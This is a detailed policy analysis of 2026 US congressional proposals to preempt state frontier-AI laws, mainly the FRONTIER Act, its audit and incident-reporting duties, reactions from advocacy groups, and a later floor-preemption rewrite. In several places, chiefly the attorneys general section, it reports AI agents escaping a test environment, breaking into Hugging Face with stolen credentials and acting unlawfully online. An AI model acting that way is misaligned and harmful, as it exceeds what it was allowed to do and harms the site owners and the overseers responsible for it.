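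Two days later, Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups wrote to congressional leaders asking them to reject the draft. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced the letter. The signatories included the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers, the Consumer Federation of America and Common Sense Media. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also signed, as did the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which White House officials consulted that month about the White House's own deal. ARI and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, did not sign, but ARI opposed the draft as firmly as anyone.

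The coalition mainly argued that development and deployment can't be cleanly separated, because companies control a model's behaviour largely through training. It cited AB 1064, a California bill against deploying or operating chatbots that posed certain risks to children. The bill was written as a rule about deployment, but critics had claimed it would force companies to change how they trained their models. The coalition also warned that preemption could prevent enforcement even if courts would have ruled against it, because an attorney general with a small budget might not bring a case that could take years to litigate.

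Some of the coalition's examples were weaker. It suggested that the draft endangered state laws requiring self-driving cars to be able to obey traffic rules before they may operate, but those laws govern use, and the draft does not preempt laws on use. The coalition's concern about chatbots is better founded, because Bullock, who wanted Congress to pass a revised version of the draft, largely agreed with it.

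### Objections to any preemption

Earlier in the week, before the sponsors released their text, ARI began running advertisements in Massachusetts that urged Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". Brad Carson, its president, told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake". He complained that the draft turned the current floor on AI rules into a federal ceiling, when states had long acted on technology while Congress stalled. A clause limited to frontier safety would not have met this objection, because it too would have stopped states from exceeding the federal standard.

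The coalition also opposed ceiling preemption in principle. It praised the draft's proposals on audits and enforcement by attorneys general, but argued that Congress could pass them without preempting anything, and asked for a federal floor that states could build on. Its final demand was less absolute, asking Congress to leave state laws alone until it could replace them, subject by subject, with "far stronger protections". A group that signed this demand could still accept a deal preempting only state laws on frontier safety, provided the federal rules were much stronger than SB 315.

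Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, asked for less in exchange for preemption. He praised the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk, but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He added that states had already done far more than the draft on child safety and consumer protection. A law that preempted only state rules on frontier AI and replaced them with rules at least as strong would meet that test.

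Bullock predicted that many opponents would accept such a trade. He thought an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly displaced only state frontier laws, and that child-safety advocates might do the same. He gave no count of groups to support this. Steinhauser's statement fits the prediction, but Carson's does not.

### Objections to the federal duties

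House Democrats objected that the draft did too little. Their Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The commission's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that many organisations thought it could not even serve as a basis for discussion. Ted Lieu of California, one of the co-chairs, said that "there's a lot of issues it does not cover", as quoted in 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. He promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year. Columbia Gorge News reported that he described pushback from civil-rights, labour and AI safety groups as "intense". The groups included the American Civil Liberties Union and unions representing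 teachers and flight attendants.

In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen listed the issues missing from the draft: AI companions, discrimination in housing and employment, consumer fraud, deepfakes and market concentration. He also said the draft left oversight to federal frameworks that did not yet exist. That criticism overlooked the duties the draft would place on frontier developers.

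These omissions matter mainly because of the preemption. A frontier safety law does not need to regulate chatbots or hiring software if states remain free to do so. If the sponsors had narrowed the preemption, much of Branch's complaint would have lost its force. The coalition would still have objected that the frontier duties "would not require a single company to actually make its product safe", a charge supported by the lack of a penalty for inadequate safety measures.

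Bullock thought some critics were asking for too much, since no other federal proposal came close to this one. He also argued that without a statute, officials would keep handling dangerous models through improvised and legally doubtful orders. On June 12, eight days after the draft appeared, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Even so, Bullock concluded that passing the draft unchanged would do more harm than good because of its broad preemption.

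### The sponsors and the industry

The sponsors answered criticism of the draft's scope mostly by pointing to its exceptions. Trahan's office said states would keep their laws on the use and deployment of AI and their general laws on civil rights, labour, copyright and privacy, and that people could still bring product-liability claims. Trahan said the draft created real accountability for the most powerful systems "without smothering American innovation". Both sponsors said they would revise the draft before introducing a bill.

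NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, broadly supported the effort and liked its provisions on education and the workforce. But its policy director, Patrick Hedger, complained to Roll Call about the "aggressive auditing regime" and about data-sharing requirements that he said could expose trade secrets. The White House was another obstacle, as it had been sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). To win over safety groups, the sponsors would have had to narrow the preemption and strengthen the audits. Both changes would have made the bill less attractive to the industry, which wanted relief from every class of state AI law.

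## The FRONTIER Act, which limits preemption to catastrophic-risk rules for frontier developers

Seven weeks after releasing the June draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier-safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of any AI model, while the bill bars state rules on only three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how companies manage it, and incident reports. This is much closer to frontier-only preemption than the earlier proposals, and several critics of the draft praised the change. But the wording on incident reports is broader than the rest, and it is unclear whether the bill displaces existing state laws.

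LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, introduced on July 23, 2026, with the same four cosponsors who had backed the draft. That week OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, cosponsor Erin Houchin of Indiana said that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill's rules the strongest yet proposed at the federal level, but doubted that they would entirely satisfy either safety advocates or the large technology companies.

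### Three tiers of federal duties

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold for a frontier model as the state laws, and its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in SB 53. A company's duties grow with its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue and spending over three years | Duties added at this tier |
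|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | A public report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework that the company must follow; a yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
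| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Assessments by a licensed outside organisation at least every six months |

In *Congress moves at tech pace*, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. He welcomes that the lowest tier has no minimum, because the June draft would have let a well-funded company with no revenue train frontier models without any federal duties.

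The compliance audit, which resembles the one in Illinois's SB 315, checks whether the company followed its own framework. In the six-monthly assessment of the largest companies, the assessor must also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, compares the audit to checking that a student has finished an essay, and the assessment to judging whether its argument is sound.

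A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the assessors and set minimum requirements for the frameworks. If an assessor found a company's safeguards inadequate, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them. The bill sets no penalty for leaving the weakness in place. But an assessor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

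The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Violating such an order would cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule might have prevented the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, depending on the government's stated reason for them.

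Companies would have to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, would be reportable even without injury or evidence of catastrophic risk. Parshall thinks loss of control includes any escape from a test environment, so the incident OpenAI disclosed that week would have required a federal report. He wants Congress to define the term to make this certain. He also points out that the Under Secretary could not compel a company to hand over documents after receiving a report.

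### What state attorneys general could do

State attorneys general would have much the same role as in the June draft. They could opt in to receive the incident reports and assessments, and those who did could sue for an injunction and the same daily penalties. SB 53 caps its penalty per violation, so in a long dispute California's attorney general could seek far more under the federal law than under state law.

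The Justice Department would again have priority over violations it was already pursuing, and a state would have to notify the department of any suit, usually before filing. If the department filed its own case after a state did, the court would have to pause the state's case on the violations the federal case covered. A U.S. attorney general who wanted to protect a favoured company could therefore pause a state's suit by filing a weaker federal one. States could not enforce the Secretary's emergency orders.

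Attorneys general would opt in under procedures written by the Under Secretary, but the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" write them and sets no deadline. Since only an attorney general who has opted in can sue, an Under Secretary who never wrote the procedures might delay state enforcement indefinitely. A state could argue that it has the right to opt in without them, but it would have to win that argument before a court would consider the company's conduct.

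### What Section 9(b) bars

Section 9(b) forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas:

- **Risk transparency:** a developer's disclosures about how it manages catastrophic risks, how it tests for them, or what a model can do, where the disclosure relates to those risks.
- **Third-party audits:** outside checks on how a developer manages catastrophic risks, including any licence or certification that a state requires for that purpose before a company trains or releases a model.
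- **Incident reporting:** a developer's reports to government about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and about other events that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm.

The bill defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except companies that only deploy one. This definition has no computing threshold, so the clause appears to protect every AI developer from state rules on these subjects. For transparency and audits, however, the protection is narrower, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as coming only from a frontier developer's frontier model. A state could still require a company with a small, specialised biology model to disclose how it prevents misuse. The first half of the incident-reporting area does not mention catastrophic risk, so it may cover developers of any size.

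Even among frontier developers, the clause covers some companies to which the main federal duties do not apply. King gives the example of a research company that has spent more than $10 billion but has no revenue. Both upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, so federal law would not require the company to have a framework or an audit. A state could not require either one, because the company would still be a frontier developer. King asks Congress to let either revenue or spending alone qualify a company for the top tier.

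The clause does not mention safety standards themselves. A state law against releasing a frontier model without a particular safeguard would not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, so the text of Section 9(b) seems not to preempt it. A company could still argue that such a law obstructed the federal scheme. The state would also have trouble enforcing the law, since it could not require the company to show an outside auditor that the safeguard worked.

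### The savings clauses

Section 9(c) preserves four kinds of state law, even where they touch one of the three subjects:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules on how deployers and users deploy or use AI, including consumer-protection, civil-rights, contract, criminal and privacy laws, provided that they impose no substantive obligations on developers over the development, training, evaluation or release of models;
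- laws that specifically protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI, such as sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and exploitation, and laws on age checks and parental controls;
- rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

The clause on minors is the strongest of the four because it has no condition about developers. A state could require a frontier developer to report every incident in which its chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm. The clause on general laws is less certain. LawAI finds little agreement among experts about what "generally applicable" means, beyond that such a law does not single out AI.

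Most laws outside the first class would not need a savings clause. California's AB 2013 requires companies to describe their training data whether or not the data relates to catastrophic risk, so Section 9(b) does not cover it. Section 9(b) also does not cover SB 942's rules on marking AI output or Colorado's new law on automated decisions. A state could also require companies to train companion chatbots to refuse to help with self-harm. The June draft would have prevented this, and the change was the most valuable one for harms-focused groups.

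As in the KIDS Act, the savings clauses provide only that "nothing in this section" affects the state laws they list, so a company could argue that a different section preempts those laws by implication. Another part of the bill would openly displace state law by making licensed assessors immune from most state and federal suits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Only people who were seriously hurt, or the families of those who died, could sue, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct, not just negligence. Developers would get no such immunity.

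### Whether "new" spares existing laws

The bill does not define "new", and how much state law the deal would displace depends on that word. If "new" duties are those that states create after the bill becomes law, California could keep enforcing SB 53 as it stands but could not strengthen it. If they are duties that go beyond the federal ones, states could enforce only the parts of their laws that match the federal rules. If they are any duties that did not exist until a state imposed them, the clause would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

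The sponsors intended to displace all three. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives those three laws, which governors had already signed, as examples. Parshall and King both admire the bill but describe its central bargain differently. Parshall also reads it as displacing the existing laws, while King writes that it would preempt "new state rules" and does not mention existing ones.

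California would have a respectable case. A court would look first at the text, and a company could argue that Congress had no reason to forbid states to "enforce" a law as well as adopt it unless it meant to reach existing laws. California could reply that Congress had no reason to write "new" if the clause covered every state duty. The summary would help the company with judges willing to consider a sponsor's explanation, but many judges give such documents little weight.

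New York and Illinois would be in a weaker position because the duties in their laws do not begin until 2027 or 2028. If Congress passed the bill before then, a company could argue that those duties were new even though the statutes already existed. Illinois's audit requirement, which starts last, would be the easiest to challenge on this ground.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions probably survive on any reading of the Act. Section 9(b) concerns disclosures and reports by a developer, whereas these provisions protect employees who disclose a danger themselves. A company would struggle to argue that a ban on punishing those employees is a rule about its own reporting.

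### No end date and no waiting period

Neither the preemption nor the federal duties in H.R. 9925 would expire. In the June draft, both would have expired after three years. News coverage made the two proposals easy to confuse. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described the draft's three-year preemption of laws on AI development immediately after introducing the FRONTIER Act. A safety advocate who trusted the federal standard might prefer a permanent law, but one who expected the standard to fall behind the technology would have no scheduled occasion to reopen it.

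The preemption also takes effect immediately. If the president had signed the bill on January 1, 2027, and courts had read it to displace SB 53, California's requirements would have ended that day. The federal duty to publish a report with each new model would have begun at once, but the Commerce Department would have had until June 30 to set up a system for receiving incident reports. Companies would have had until January 1, 2028, to publish their frameworks and arrange their first compliance audits.

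The assessments of the largest companies would have come even later, because they become due one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an assessor able to do the work, and the bill sets no deadline for that licence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the regulations that the Under Secretary would first have to write, including those on assessors' conflicts of interest and the loss of a licence. Parshall adds that the bill appropriates no money for the office.

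In that example, the main losses in the first year would be California's framework requirement and, for up to six months, its incident reports. States would lose little auditing, because the only state audit requirement, in Illinois, does not begin until 2028. This gap would disappear if preemption took effect only when each federal duty did.

Parshall is more worried that a court might strike down the federal disclosure rules but leave the preemption in place. This could happen, since xAI has already challenged Colorado's disclosure requirements as compelled speech. The bill doesn't make preemption depend on the federal rules surviving, so states might then be unable to require the same disclosures. He thinks adding one sentence to the bill would fix this.

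### A medical chatbot that injures a patient

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that drafting flaws could extend the preemption to state laws on harms to patients and consumers. ARI does not identify the flawed wording, but the incident-reporting area is the most likely source of the problem.

Suppose that after the bill takes effect, a state requires developers of medical chatbots to tell its health department whenever an error injures a patient. A start-up has trained a small model to answer questions about medication. A woman follows the model's advice to take twice the safe dose of a blood thinner and is hospitalised. The start-up does not report the error, and when the state sues, the start-up argues that Section 9(b) preempts the law.

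The start-up is an AI developer under the bill, even though its model is far from the frontier. The state's requirement is new on any of the three readings, since the state passed it after the bill took effect and federal law has no equivalent. It also concerns a developer's report to a state agency. On an ordinary reading, an overdose caused by bad advice is a "safety or security incident involving an AI model". The bill's examples include the "material failure of a safety mitigation", and a filter's failure to block the dose would fit that description.

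The state would reply that the bill calls this subject "frontier AI incident reporting", and that the next paragraph covers "other events" bearing on catastrophic harm, which suggests that the incidents in the first paragraph should bear on it too. The start-up could point out that every other paragraph in the list mentions catastrophic risk or catastrophic harm as a limit, so Congress presumably left it out of this one on purpose. Although the wording favours the start-up, the bill's purpose favours the state, and a judge might well side with the state. But a small health department could decide against years of litigation.

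The savings clauses help only if the state drafts its law differently. As written, the law targets AI developers, so it is not generally applicable, and it protects patients of every age, so the clause on minors does not save it. A law requiring hospitals to report injuries caused by the chatbots they use would survive as a rule on deployers. A law requiring reports from anyone who offers a medical chatbot to the public would probably survive too, because a duty to report injuries after release does not regulate how the company trains or tests its model. But the start-up both built the chatbot and offers it, and the bill excludes only companies that are "solely" deployers, so the start-up could still argue that this law is preempted.

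If the start-up won, nobody would have to report the overdose under either law, because an injury to one patient is not a critical safety incident under the federal rules. The woman could still sue for negligence.

ARI's warning is therefore justified for incident reports, but much less so for the other two subjects. A state could still require the developer of a medical chatbot to publish the chatbot's error rates or pay for an outside test of its accuracy, because neither rule concerns catastrophic risk. Congress could fix the problem with incident reports by replacing "safety or security incidents" with "critical safety incidents", a term the bill already defines.

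### Praise and endorsement

Within a week of the FRONTIER Act's introduction, Lori Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable statements from what it called a "broad coalition". Most of the AI safety and auditing groups in the collection praised the bill without asking Congress to pass it as written.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft and "very much a step in the right direction", but said important issues remained. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, considered it the strongest federal proposal to date. It wanted Congress to clarify the auditing provisions and leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now, another advocacy group, said the bill was not perfect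 but also called it the strongest federal frontier bill so far, and credited the states with the work it built on.

Charlie Bullock had concluded that passing the June draft unchanged would do more harm than good. He called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted some flaws fixed and thought it would be hard to pass. His response fits his own prediction that narrower preemption would change minds in the AI safety community.

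Others supported the bill more strongly. King urged House committees to approve it and send it to the floor, although he wanted its thresholds amended. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought it "actually worth going for". Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed it as the most complete federal framework yet for such verification. Fathom had an obvious reason to support the bill, since its central idea is the use of licensed outside assessors.

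Public Knowledge changed its position more than any other group that had opposed the June draft. It had warned that the draft's preemption would keep states from passing even light-touch rules on AI transparency and evaluation. Its senior policy counsel, Nicholas Garcia, later called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)" for binding rules on frontier models. In its *ICYMI*, Lori Trahan's office describes this as an endorsement and says that the narrower preemption answered the group's central concern. Garcia's quoted words rank the bill above other proposals but don't call for passing it. The bill still prevents states from requiring transparency and evaluation for catastrophic risk, though it now offers federal rules on the same subjects in exchange. The shift matters because Public Knowledge is a consumer group, and consumer groups had been among the firmest opponents of earlier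 proposals.

### ARI's objections

ARI acknowledged that the sponsors had addressed some critical concerns, but its president, Brad Carson, said the preemption clause still left "a serious hole" in the oversight of AI models. He objected that state laws would lose force immediately, while the private market for assessing companies would take years to set up. He also said that without a sunset, the bill would permanently constrain the states. ARI noted that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

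The complaint about whistleblowers is mostly right. The bill lets any member of the public, which would include employees, report a critical safety incident confidentially. But the channel does not cover other violations, such as a company's failure to follow its own framework, and the bill does not protect employees from being fired for reporting. The June draft did protect whistleblowers, and Parshall considered those protections the draft's best-designed provision.

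Carson's last objection, unrelated to the states, was that the bill would let a company decide for itself whether a dangerous model's benefits outweighed its risks before releasing it. The government could step in only if the risk was imminent. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* later made the broader argument that no law or proposal yet required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. ARI said that the three leading developers had each walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the previous two years, and promised a detailed proposal of its own.

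In June, Carson had objected to preemption itself. In July, he objected mostly to particular defects, nearly all of which Congress could fix while keeping a national standard. That is some evidence that ARI had become willing to discuss terms. But Carson had not withdrawn his earlier statement, and a sunset clause would not satisfy a group that rejected ceiling preemption altogether.

### Labour, civil-rights and child-safety groups

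Trahan's office did not quote a labour union, the American Civil Liberties Union or Common Sense Media among the bill's supporters. A sponsor would naturally leave out critics, so the omission does not show whether these groups opposed the new bill, disliked it less than the old one or had not yet taken a position.

In June, Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, said that "we oppose preemption of state authority to regulate the development and implementation of AI", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. She was responding to the House draft, but her objection applies to any preemption of state AI rules, however narrow. Demand Progress's coalition had taken a less absolute position, asking for much stronger federal protections first. The FRONTIER Act's assessments are stronger than any in state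 law, but the act has no penalty for inadequate safeguards, so those groups could reasonably say it falls short.

The new bill removed most of what civil-rights and child-safety groups had specifically complained about. Section 9(b) does not cover laws on discrimination, and Section 9(c) protects laws on minors even when they impose duties on developers. These groups would lose little directly if the bill passed, so they would have less reason to join safety advocates in fighting it.

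### The bill in committee

The technology industry was more reserved about the bill than about earlier proposals. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, called for a federal framework for evaluating national-security risks and described the broader June draft as "a constructive starting point". The new preemption clause would change little for most of TechNet's members, because they do not train frontier models and the state chatbot, transparency and discrimination laws would still apply to them.

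By September 17 the House had only referred the bill to committee. Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing when the House returned in November, and that the pieces of the June draft could be recombined for a floor vote in December. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thought the bill's core could move quickly because large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party audits. Fortune's August opinion article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) warned that a dispute over preemption could still block a law that both sides otherwise wanted.

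## The November 2026 rewrite, which would let stronger state laws stand

The FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing on September 24, 2026, when 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI companies without preempting state laws. Eight weeks later, Lori Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill that would give them much of what they wanted by preempting only state rules that protect people less than the federal ones do. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the meantime, which improved the rewrite's chances in Congress but gave President Trump no new reason to sign it.

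### The attorneys general turn to frontier safety

New York Attorney General Letitia James led the letter, and the attorneys general of 23 other states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa signed it. The count in the headline of ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) excludes New York.

The attorneys general relied mainly on the July attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI admitted that its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a testing environment and broken into the site with stolen credentials. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), which summarises the letter, says a person who did the same would probably have committed a crime. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their own agents had acted dangerously and unlawfully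 on the open internet. The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that can teach a model to take reckless measures by rewarding it for reaching a goal and penalising it for failing. They said the industry had known about this behaviour for years.

They wanted any federal law to include:

- federal oversight of safety testing and standards, led by experts in model safety;
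- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings;
- safety decisions by experienced leaders who do not have to maximise profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- a ban on preempting state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

The attorneys general also cited the industry's own requests for regulation, according to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs had asked for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had urged the United States to lead international coordination.

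They had a practical reason to insist on state authority. They wrote that they were already working to hold the companies "accountable under existing state laws". Infobae, relaying Politico, reported that California was examining the Hugging Face incident and speeding up use of its new AI safety laws, while New York was investigating OpenAI over possible risks to consumers. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from adopting or enforcing certain rules, so it might have cut California's inquiry short if courts had read it to displace SB 53. Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison put both conditions about state authority in the heading of his announcement, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

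Earlier letters had focused on other dangers. According to the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), the November 2025 letter concerned scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions, especially for children and older people. The May 2026 letter concerned children online. None of the five demands in September dealt specifically with children or consumers. Those demands were a gain for AI safety advocates because a large group of state enforcers had now argued for frontier rules and state authority together.

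But the group was smaller and much less bipartisan. Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma was the only Republican among the 24 state attorneys general, whereas about 19 Republicans had signed the letter against the KIDS Act four months earlier. Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Dave Yost of Ohio, the Republicans who had sponsored that letter, did not sign this one. A conservative official could oppose the KIDS Act to protect state powers and children. Signing the September letter, six weeks before an election, also meant supporting federal supervision of an industry that a Republican president wanted to leave largely alone. The request for supervision or the timing could explain why so few Republicans signed. Republican attorneys general have so far defended state laws on children much more readily than state laws on catastrophic risk.

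### Trahan's summary

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of "her updated" FRONTIER Act, which Targeted News Service reproduces, and promised the full text later. By November 29, she had not published it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The summary replaces the bar on "new substantive obligations" with what Trahan calls "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the bill and keep more protective ones in force. This largely settles the dispute over the word "new", because a state law's age shouldn't matter under a floor, and California could strengthen SB 53 at any time.

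*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays more details from Politico. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents. It would also make companies disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to develop their own successors largely without people, and submit to audits of it. This addition responds to a growing difficulty for auditors. Nat Purser of AVERI, which supports audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press of the models that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing" (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

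Lau and colleagues report that Jay Obernolte had not agreed to these changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. His reluctance is understandable, since he had supported the 2025 moratorium and his office had presented the July bill as "a national, risk-based framework". A floor would set a national minimum but not one uniform rule.

Much depends on the floor's scope and starting date, and Trahan has not released the wording. The floor might cover the same three subjects as the July clause (risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports) or more. ARI complained in July that state laws would lose force before the federal replacements were ready. A floor would fix that only if courts compared state laws with the federal duties already in force. Otherwise, a state rule could still give way to a stronger federal rule that companies did not yet have to follow.

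### What the midterms changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Obernolte's bill will expire with the old Congress in January, so someone will have to reintroduce it, and Democrats will then decide which version reaches the House floor. Trahan sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has handled the bill. A united Democratic majority could pass her version in the House without Republican votes.

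The Senate is harder, because Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If every member voted and Democrats held exactly 259 House seats, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans are interested, including Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House with more than two dozen members from both parties. But joining a caucus is much easier than voting against a president of one's own party.

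The Associated Press reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. He has encouraged companies to police themselves, and in September he and several technology executives signed an accord that relies mostly on voluntary measures but leaves room for later regulation. Trahan's rewrite would instead impose substantial federal duties and let states add to them. Democrats could attach it to a spending or defense bill that Trump wanted, much as supporters of preemption tried to do with their own proposal in 2025, but they might then have to risk that bill failing.

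The election did more to block unwelcome laws than to help pass new ones. From January, no broad preemption bill can reach the floor of either house without help from Democratic leaders. States therefore have less reason to accept a bad deal for fear of a worse one, at least for two years. The administration can still sue states and try to put conditions on grants under the December 2025 order without a new law.

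State politics moved the same way. Democrats won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, took full control of six more state governments, and will hold 30 governorships. More states may now want to pass their own frontier laws. They have some encouragement from voters, 56% of whom called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, so many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. The firm sees room for the parties to agree on frontier safety but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

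### Which law is "more protective"

Under a floor, someone has to compare state and federal laws. The table does this for several state duties, assuming the rewrite keeps the July bill's federal duties.

| State duty | Federal duty in the July bill | Likely result under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| California: report most incidents within 15 days | 72 hours | The state deadline gives way |
| California and Illinois: report within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | The state deadline stands, unless the rewrite matches it |
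| New York: report incidents within 72 hours | 72 hours | Unclear |
| California and Illinois: protect whistleblowers | A confidential channel for reporting incidents, but no protection against dismissal | The state protection stands |
| Illinois: a yearly audit with a published report | For the largest companies, an outside assessment at least every six months | Open to dispute |

New York's deadline equals the federal one, so it is unclear whether the rewrite would preempt it. According to Politico, the rewrite would preempt only "less stringent" state laws, which would spare an equal one. Broadband Breakfast describes it as saving "more protective" laws, which might not protect an equal one. The company's deadline is the same either way, but if New York's law stays in force, the state can seek its own penalties even when a Justice Department suit has paused its case under the federal law.

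The audits are harder to rank. Under the July bill, the outside assessor would send its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Illinois requires audits half as often, but the developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days. This example assumes that the federal law makes less of its findings public.

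Suppose that in February one of the largest companies stops testing whether a model can evade human control, a safety test that its published framework promises. The federal assessor discovers this in June and tells the company and the government. Officials could sue, because the company has to follow its framework, but if they didn't, the public might never hear about the missing test. The Illinois auditor discovers it in December, and by the end of January customers, journalists and state legislators can read about it. The federal assessment finds the problem six months sooner, but the state audit gives people outside government a way to put pressure on the company.

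Whether someone thinks the federal assessment protects people more than the Illinois audit will depend on whether they trust federal officials to act. Measurement can't settle that disagreement, so the result would depend on the statute's rules for how courts compare the laws.

If a court compared the two audit systems as a whole and judged the federal one stronger, Illinois would lose both its yearly audit schedule and its published report. A duty-by-duty comparison would let Illinois keep its publication rule. But that rule covers the report of the state audit, so if the state audit were preempted, there would be no report to publish unless Illinois amended its law to cover the federal assessments.

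Congress could avoid most of this by letting both laws stand whenever a company can obey both. The company in the example would then undergo three outside examinations a year, two federal and one for Illinois. It could still object that publishing an auditor's findings would obstruct the federal system, because the findings might reveal weaknesses to attackers. Illinois would answer that its law allows redactions.

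The ranking might also differ from one company to another. For a developer with $1 billion in revenue and $2 billion in recent spending on AI, the July bill would require only a yearly audit of whether it followed its framework. If that federal audit stayed confidential, the Illinois audit would be more protective, because it checks much the same things and its results are made public.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide such questions. If the bill doesn't name a decision-maker, judges will decide, usually after a company refuses to obey a state law and the state sues. Congress could instead give the decision to the Under Secretary, but that official would serve a president who wants fewer state AI rules. Congress could also let each state judge its own law, though few states would find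 theirs too weak. California and Illinois already do this when they decide whether a federal rule is good enough to accept in place of their own.

A definition of "more protective" would help more than the choice of judge. The federal health-privacy rules, which also set a floor, list what makes a state law "more stringent", such as giving patients more access to their records. An AI bill could likewise define a state rule as more protective if it requires more frequent audits, covers more companies or makes more information public. A state would then need to show only one of these, and the Illinois audit would survive.

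### The panel on December 1

Three people with different stakes in preemption debated it at a Washington conference on December 1. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that all three wanted more AI oversight but disagreed about how much of it the federal government should control.

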